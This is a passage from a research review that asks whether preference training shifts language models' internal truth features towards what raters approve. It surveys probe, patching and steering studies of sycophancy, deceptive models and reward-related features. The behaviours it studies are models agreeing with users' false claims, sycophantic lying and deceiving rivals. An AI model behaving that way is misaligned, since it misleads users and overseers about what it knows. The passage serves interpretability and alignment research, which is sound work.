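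It would help to add tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it, such as addressing a letter to Pennsylvania's governor. Suppose a feature follows the truth on 70 of 100 conflict facts and belief on the other 30, and it guides the model's behaviour in both direct questions and indirect tasks. Raters approve popular answers to direct questions and correct results in indirect tasks.

| Intervention | Direct questions answered correctly | Direct answers approved | Indirect tasks both correct and approved |
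|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Push towards truth | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Push towards belief | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Raters prefer a false answer to the direct questions, but on the indirect tasks they prefer the answer that depends on the true facts. If pushing the feature changes the model's answers to both, the feature supplies facts that the model uses beyond the direct questions. If pushing it changed only the direct answers, that would suggest that the model stores the facts elsewhere and uses this feature to select what it outputs when asked directly. If the model bypassed the feature entirely, pushing it would change neither.

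Researchers would also need to push the activity equally far in random directions, to see how much any disturbance changes the answers. A direction that is easy to read may still be a poor way to influence the model. In the model that had learned to deceive rivals, Jayabahu pushed along the direction that identified the secret number perfectly, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

None of this separates an unchanged feature from a repurposed one if the model answers correctly in both cases, but changing the audience might. Researchers could tell the model that its judges have an answer key, or that they have no sources and little time, and apply the same push to the feature each time. If later layers use the feature to predict approval, the push should change the answer more when the judges can check it, whereas the audience should matter much less if those layers use the feature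 to report the truth. An audience effect still wouldn't prove that the feature was repurposed, because a model could use an unchanged truth feature first and adjust to its audience in a later step.

### Controls for blaming preference training

If a feature in a finished assistant tracks acceptability, preference training may not be the cause. The base model's feature may already have marked the Philadelphia statement as true, so the first comparison has to be with the base model.

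Researchers can make this comparison with a frozen probe, trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the later one, or with a refitted probe, trained again on the later model. Du and colleagues found that the two did about equally well on a further-trained Mistral model, though this was on ordinary factual statements. The frozen probe tests whether the original direction still responds in the same way. A refitted probe trained on all four groups tests whether the truth is still available anywhere in the model's activity. If the frozen probe fails on conflict statements and the refitted one succeeds, the model still has the information, but the original direction no longer carries it.

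Refitted and frozen probes can each mislead when used alone. Jayabahu tested one model under different prompts without changing its parameters. On the same trials under one prompt, a refitted probe scored 0.080 for truth and a frozen one scored 0.986, although both had been perfect on conversations with allies. A difference between refitted probes can therefore come from the fitting rather than the model. A frozen probe can fail when training has merely rotated the direction that represents truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for models whose parameters they had changed.

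The second comparison is with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. When Laubrock tested whether models could tell human writing from AI writing, the change in their answers arose during supervised fine-tuning in both model families that had a checkpoint for each stage. Comparing only the base and final models could have led someone to blame preference training. The example dialogues also shouldn't come from preference-trained models, which could pass on the influence of earlier raters. The control is sometimes unusable, as when Du and colleagues had to drop a fine-tuned Mistral checkpoint because its results on their statements were no better than guessing.

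With the checkpoint, researchers can also look for where the change happened. The model's activity at each word can depend on earlier words but not later ones, so if a prompt gives a statement and then asks whether it is true, the activity at the statement's words cannot depend on the question. In activation patching, researchers copy activity from the preference-trained model into the fine-tuned one. If copying it at the statement's words makes the fine-tuned model give the popular answer, the representation of the statement has probably changed. If copying works only at the words after the statement, the change is more likely to be in the readout.

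Model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, shows how deep in the network the altered parameters are. Laubrock's results on AI writing are a reason not to assume that a change in the early layers alters representation and a change in the late layers alters readout. Stitching traced the change to early layers, but from the middle of the network onwards, patching transferred it only at the words after the text.

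The third comparison is with a model trained from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, with the same prompts and amount of training, but rewarded for matching an answer key instead of for raters' approval. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake a general effect of reinforcement learning for an effect of rater approval. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average score of deception probes on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, although the training had not rewarded the models for evading the probes.

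Suppose a frozen probe correctly classifies 90% of conflict statements in the fine-tuned model, 60% after training on approval, and 85% after training on correctness. Approval training lowered the score by 30 points, but correctness training also lowered it by 5, so only about 25 points are due to the choice of reward. The test should use conflict statements that neither kind of training covered. Otherwise, one model may have learned the tested facts from the answer key and the other the popular errors from the raters, and the 25-point difference would measure what each model had memorised.

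## What has been found inside preference-trained models

If preference training shifted a truth feature towards what raters approve, a probe trained on the base model should work less well on the assistant made from it. A few researchers have tested this. Others have examined the internal activity of finished assistants as they agree with a user's false claim, or have searched for features that respond to reward. All the studies of internal activity use open models, because outsiders can't inspect it in models like Claude or GPT.

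### The truth direction before and after training

Du and colleagues compared the base and further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each probe on five collections of true and false statements and tested it on a sixth, so a probe could succeed only if it used something that different subjects have in common. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Llama.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Assistant's probe on assistant | Base probe on assistant |
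|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

When tested on the assistant, the base model's probe did better than the assistant's own in three collections and slightly worse in the other three. The two directions were also about equally good at changing the assistant's TRUE-or-FALSE answers, never differing by more than 4 percentage points in any collection. On cities, pushing the assistant's activity along its own direction to flip its answers produced 88% of the largest possible change, and pushing it along the base model's direction produced 90%.

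The method can detect a direction that does change. Adding the assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%.

So training did not shift the truth feature on these statements. But Du and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous facts, on which truth and acceptability coincide, and a direction that tracked popular belief in both models would give the same results. The city statements, which come from Marks and Tegmark's collection, are slightly stronger evidence because they include obscure places such as Bokaro in India. A feature that tracked only what raters already believe would have little basis for separating true statements from false ones about such places. Still, hardly anyone believes Bokaro is in another country, so raters have no false belief that could shift the feature away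 from the truth.

The comparisons also don't isolate preference training, because neither one tests the same model just before and just after it. Meta trained the Llama assistant in several stages, and the fine-tuned Llama model in the study comes from a separate project that started from the same base model.

A test of how the models store individual facts gave more mixed results. Copying the base model's activity for a fact into the assistant nearly always worked, but copying from the assistant into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that further training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. A probe carried over from the base model could miss anything new, so its success doesn't rule out an additional feature that tracks acceptability.

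### Which stage of training changes the answers

The developers of OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3 published copies of their models from each stage of training, so Laubrock could separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of later training. The table shows how well the models' answers distinguished true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is the maximum.

| Statements | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
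|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous facts | OLMo 2 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Miscellaneous facts | Apertus | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| Miscellaneous facts | OLMo 3 | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Negated city statements | OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Negated city statements | Apertus | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Negated city statements | OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The last column shows the scores after DPO and, in these models, reinforcement learning. These stages changed the scores by 0.07 on average and by at most 0.26, whereas fine-tuning changed one score by more than 5. For simple statements, this favours the outcome in which preference training changes neither the truth feature nor its influence on the answer.

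Probe scores mostly changed little. On miscellaneous facts, they went from 2.15 to 2.05 in OLMo 2 and from 1.95 to 2.09 in Apertus. In OLMo 3, they fell from 1.89 to 1.64. The scores for OLMo 3's answers fell too, so that model may have lost some of the information itself. Most of the drop in its answer scores happened during fine-tuning, before preference training.

Laubrock concludes that further training mainly changes the readout, but OLMo 2 is a partial exception. Fine-tuning had taught it to judge negated statements. Copying the fine-tuned model's activity at the words of the statement into the base model, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement. It still produced 75% when the statement came before the question, so that the copied activity could not depend on the question. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement. Apertus improved on the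 same answers, but the activity at the statement's words never produced more than 23% of the improvement. The activity after the statement carried nearly all of it, which indicates that training changed the readout in that model.

The improvement probably came from relevant examples. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among the roughly 940,000 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2. To test the effect of a small number of examples, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The model scored 4.28 on new texts of the same kind when trained with correct labels, compared with 0.13 when trained with random ones.

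Another version of the model learned from labels based on the stereotype that formal texts come from AI. This resembles training on raters who share a mistaken rule of thumb. On textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal, the model scored 0.32, compared with 0.03 after training on random labels. On newspaper articles, where the AI texts were less formal, it scored −0.35, compared with −0.06, though that difference could be chance. Results from probes on the texts themselves changed little. This suggests that a small amount of training on a shared error can change the readout while leaving the underlying information in place, as in the bypassed outcome. But the effects were small, and the model learned by imitation rather than from people's choices between its answers.

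A probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers before any preference training. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which had only learned to predict text. On true and false claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and a probe 71.0%. On yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the answer was uncertain. If a probe finds a truth in an assistant's internal activity that its answer omits, that is therefore weak evidence that preference training caused the answer to bypass a feature, unless the base model's answer did use it.

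### What the activity contains when a model agrees

A model that agrees when a user says 18 − 12 is 5 would also agree if the user said 6, and the two replies could have the same form. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's internal activity differs between these cases. They used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion.

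In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. Directions from the middle layers separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The model's activity therefore still differed between true and false claims when it agreed with both, which favours the bypassed outcome over a shift.

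One weakness is that the model hardly ever gave in to false claims on these easy questions unless the researchers interfered with it. The false agreements used to find the direction were apparently text the researchers supplied. A model could well register the error more clearly when it reads an agreement it would not have produced than when it has just been persuaded to agree.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between true and false statements presented alone, and then between prompts in which a user stated a correct belief and prompts in which a user stated a mistaken one. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads whose output differed most in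 the first comparison were also in the top 15 in the second, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on statements presented alone (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that models register a user's error and agree anyway. The evidence that they register the error is good, because the overlap in heads fell to 5 of 15 when a control task no longer involved judging correctness. But if these heads carried the model's only truth feature, silencing them should also have reduced its accuracy on statements presented alone. Later layers may use the heads' signal mainly to determine whether the model contradicts someone. That would resemble the repurposed outcome, but Pandey found a similar overlap in a small Qwen base model, so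 preference training need not have caused it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a partly contrary result in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, each accompanied by a user's wrong opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. To see how the answer formed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each earlier layer to show what the model would answer if processing stopped there.

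Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the correct answer at around layer 16 when the prompt contained no user opinion. When the prompt included one, the model did not strongly favour the correct answer at any layer, and by about layer 19 it clearly favoured the user's answer. This doesn't fit the idea that the model first strongly favours the correct answer and then switches to the user's.

The findings may still be compatible, because the logit lens shows which answer is forming and can miss information that doesn't yet influence that answer. A model's activity could mark the user's claim as false even though the correct option never ranks first. The studies also counted different questions. Wang and colleagues included questions on which the model had no firm answer, so adopting the user's suggestion didn't override one. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed such questions.

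### A separate direction for agreeing

On matters of opinion, a model can give in to the user without saying anything false. If the same direction controls giving in on facts and on opinions, it probably has more to do with the user than with the truth. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared both kinds of giving in, using conversations where the model first corrected a false claim or declined to take sides, and the user then pushed back.

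In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for giving in on opinions and giving in on facts had a cosine similarity of 0.84. A probe trained on opinions scored 0.87 at recognising when the model had given in on a fact, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.91. Gemma therefore seems to have something close to a general feature for giving in, while Llama seems to represent the two cases more separately. However, the researchers measured activations at the end of each reply, so the probes may partly have detected what the model had just written.

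Baez and colleagues steered models by adding a direction to their internal activity. In Gemma, the opinion direction raised or lowered sycophancy on facts about as well as the fact direction did. In Llama, the opinion direction worked much less well on facts. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3-30B to increase false agreement while barely changing true agreement, and to reduce true agreement with little effect on false agreement. Excessive praise had its own direction, which they could also steer separately.

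Pandey found that the directions for opinions and for factual errors were nearly at right angles in five models, which is closer to the result for Llama than to the one for Gemma. Pandey measured these directions at the end of the prompt, before the model replies, so they may reflect how the model processes a claim more than whether it will agree with it.

These results make the bypassed outcome plausible for sycophancy. But the directions concern agreement with the user, and the experiments did not look for a feature that tracks what raters in general would accept.

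### Comparing sycophancy before and after training

Separate directions in a finished assistant could date from pretraining rather than preference training. Pandey compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that share a base model. Sycophancy fell from 39% in version 3.1 to 3.5% in version 3.3, but the number of attention heads used both to judge statements and to judge a user's claims fell only from 57 to 51, out of a possible 72. Removing the direction that marks a user's claim as mistaken raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey takes the larger effect as a sign that the newer model depends more on that direction, although a model that starts at 3.5% also has more room to get worse.

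Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B further trained with DPO, changed in the opposite direction. It was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, yet the correlation between the heads' importance in the two settings was almost the same, 0.848 compared with 0.846. This comparison is one of the most relevant to re-functioning because the training made the model agree with more false claims. The result favours a change in readout, but the measure is coarse, since heads could keep their ranking while the content of their signals changed.

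Pandey also ran a controlled experiment, training Mistral and Gemma with DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers that favoured resisting the user's mistakes. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained to recognise a user's false claims remained about as good at recognising false statements in general. Its score changed by less than 0.026, compared with less than 0.002 after training on neutral pairs. Preference training can therefore change sycophancy a lot with little effect on how well such a probe works on other false statements. But Pandey's training rewarded the truth, so there was no reason to expect it to shift a truth feature towards acceptability.

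Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a larger change between base and chat models. They trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. They then tested whether the probes could recognise sycophantic lying, their term for a model dropping its own answer to a science question in favour of one preferred by a user who claims expertise. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and Llama 70B, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.59 and 0.62 respectively in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

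A truth feature that had shifted towards acceptability might produce this drop, because it would no longer mark the answer the user wants as false. But there are other explanations. Each model produced its own answers for the test, so the base and chat models may have given in to the user on different questions and for different reasons. The chat models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of preference training.

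Another problem is that Ying and colleagues counted an answer as a lie whenever the model switched from its earlier answer to the user's. The user's claimed expertise is some evidence that the user is right, so a truth feature that works properly might mark the new answer as true. A probe would then detect no lie, because the model's activity would not contain one.

The information needed to recognise these cases was still present. A probe trained on examples of sycophantic lying recognised other examples almost perfectly, and a single probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them. However, steering Llama 8B along a direction common to all the kinds made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while steering it along most directions specific to one kind made it slightly better. A truth direction that works on many kinds of statement may therefore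 be easy for researchers to detect but contribute little to the model's answers.

### Giving in or being persuaded

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) examine whether models really change their judgement. They argue that models revise their answers in response to any information in the prompt, and that sycophancy occurs when models give too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on questions that the models otherwise answered correctly.

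All four models also followed false claims from other sources. They followed an apparently credible source far more often than they followed the user, and they followed it more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim had somewhat more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

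The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the answers were aimed at pleasing that user.

This resembles the change of audience that could help separate a repurposed truth feature from an unchanged one, but it is a weaker test. Both prompts told the model that its score depended only on being correct, and neither described a judge who would reward a popular error. A habit that training instilled because it won approval might also persist when nobody is there to approve. The result is therefore evidence against the model working out what its present audience wants, but it provides little evidence about what past training selected for.

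Models that were less swayed by users were also less swayed by good evidence. In a wider test, in which the suggested answer was correct half the time, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions to be less sycophantic lowered both rates, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. In open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and mostly preserved the models' other abilities, but the models also responded less to corrections from reliable sources.

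If sycophancy uses the same mechanisms as learning from the prompt, a truth feature that moves towards a user's claim may still be tracking truth, but with too much weight on weak evidence. How far this applies to smaller models is uncertain. In the models that Wang and colleagues tested, a user's stated expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, so the user's word hardly seems to have functioned as evidence in those models.

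### Features that track reward

A feature for acceptability would have to carry information about what training rewarded. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in small models. In one task, they used reinforcement learning to train models to write positive film reviews. The reward was the sum of the emotional ratings people had given to individual words, so "great" raised it and "dreadful" lowered it.

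The researchers converted the models' activity into a sparser list of features that are easier to interpret, then trained probes to estimate the reward of each word. The estimates had the right sign for 76% to 92% of words, depending on the model and on whether the word was positive or negative, but they ranked the words poorly. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match, the best model scored 0.093 and the other two scored below 0.05. One model's probe gave "precious" a negative value, although people had rated it strongly positive.

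Probes did far better at a coarser task. After DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, they were at least 99.9% accurate at distinguishing text that the training should favour from text that it should discourage. But the researchers had used a language model to rewrite passages as more or less toxic, dangerous or biased, and a base model may well represent such obvious differences already. Their baseline was an untrained probe, so the comparison doesn't show whether preference training created the feature or gave an existing one a new role.

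Removing features that seemed related to the reward gave some evidence that the models used them. In the review task, removing them lowered the average reward of one model's texts from 1.95 to 1.69 and another's from 2.07 to 1.96, but made no difference in a third. None of the rewards depended on whether a statement was true, so Marks and colleagues could not have found a truth feature that had come to respond to something else. Their results make it plausible that a model has reward-related features alongside its truth features. If it does, training could raise approval by giving the reward-related features more influence on the answer, without changing what the truth features respond to.

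### Where truth and expectation differ

Statements that are true but unexpected, or false but expected, show more clearly whether a probe tracks truth or expectation. Ying and colleagues tested this by telling an assistant to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as the violations. With these labels, a probe that tracked only truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectation would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the dishonest role and tested on ordinary statements scored about 0.28, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise truth with the labels reversed.

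The user in this test expects a falsehood because of an instruction, and both parties know it is false. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expects a falsehood because they believe it. A model could handle the first case by representing the role it has to play, but it could handle the second only by representing what people mistakenly believe.

Rimsky and colleagues (2024), as described by Ying and colleagues, found that steering a model along directions derived from sycophancy slightly changed its scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. This hints at a link between agreeing with a user and repeating a popular error, but the study measured only answers, so it leaves open whether any truth feature marked the errors as true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad studied a related case. In their main tests, the wrong answers were the ones that a separate language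 model rated most plausible. A plausible wrong answer to an exam question may or may not be one that most people believe, and they did not probe the truth of the options.

None of these studies polled people on a set of statements, sorted the statements by whether they were true and whether people believed them, and probed one model just before and just after preference training. None rewarded a model for answers that raters wrongly believed and compared it with a copy trained on an answer key. Pandey's DPO experiment has much of the necessary setup, including a control with neutral pairs, but its rewards favoured correct answers.

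The steering experiments also measured only direct answers or the tendency to agree. They did not check whether a model that names the popular answer still relies on the true one for another task, such as addressing a letter to Pennsylvania's governor. Researchers have done little to examine the insides of the models that learned the most convincing falsehoods. A probe built from two unrelated examples failed on the misleading programs of Wen and colleagues, and *Machine Bullshit* measured its sales assistants' beliefs using one of the model's outputs rather than its internal states.
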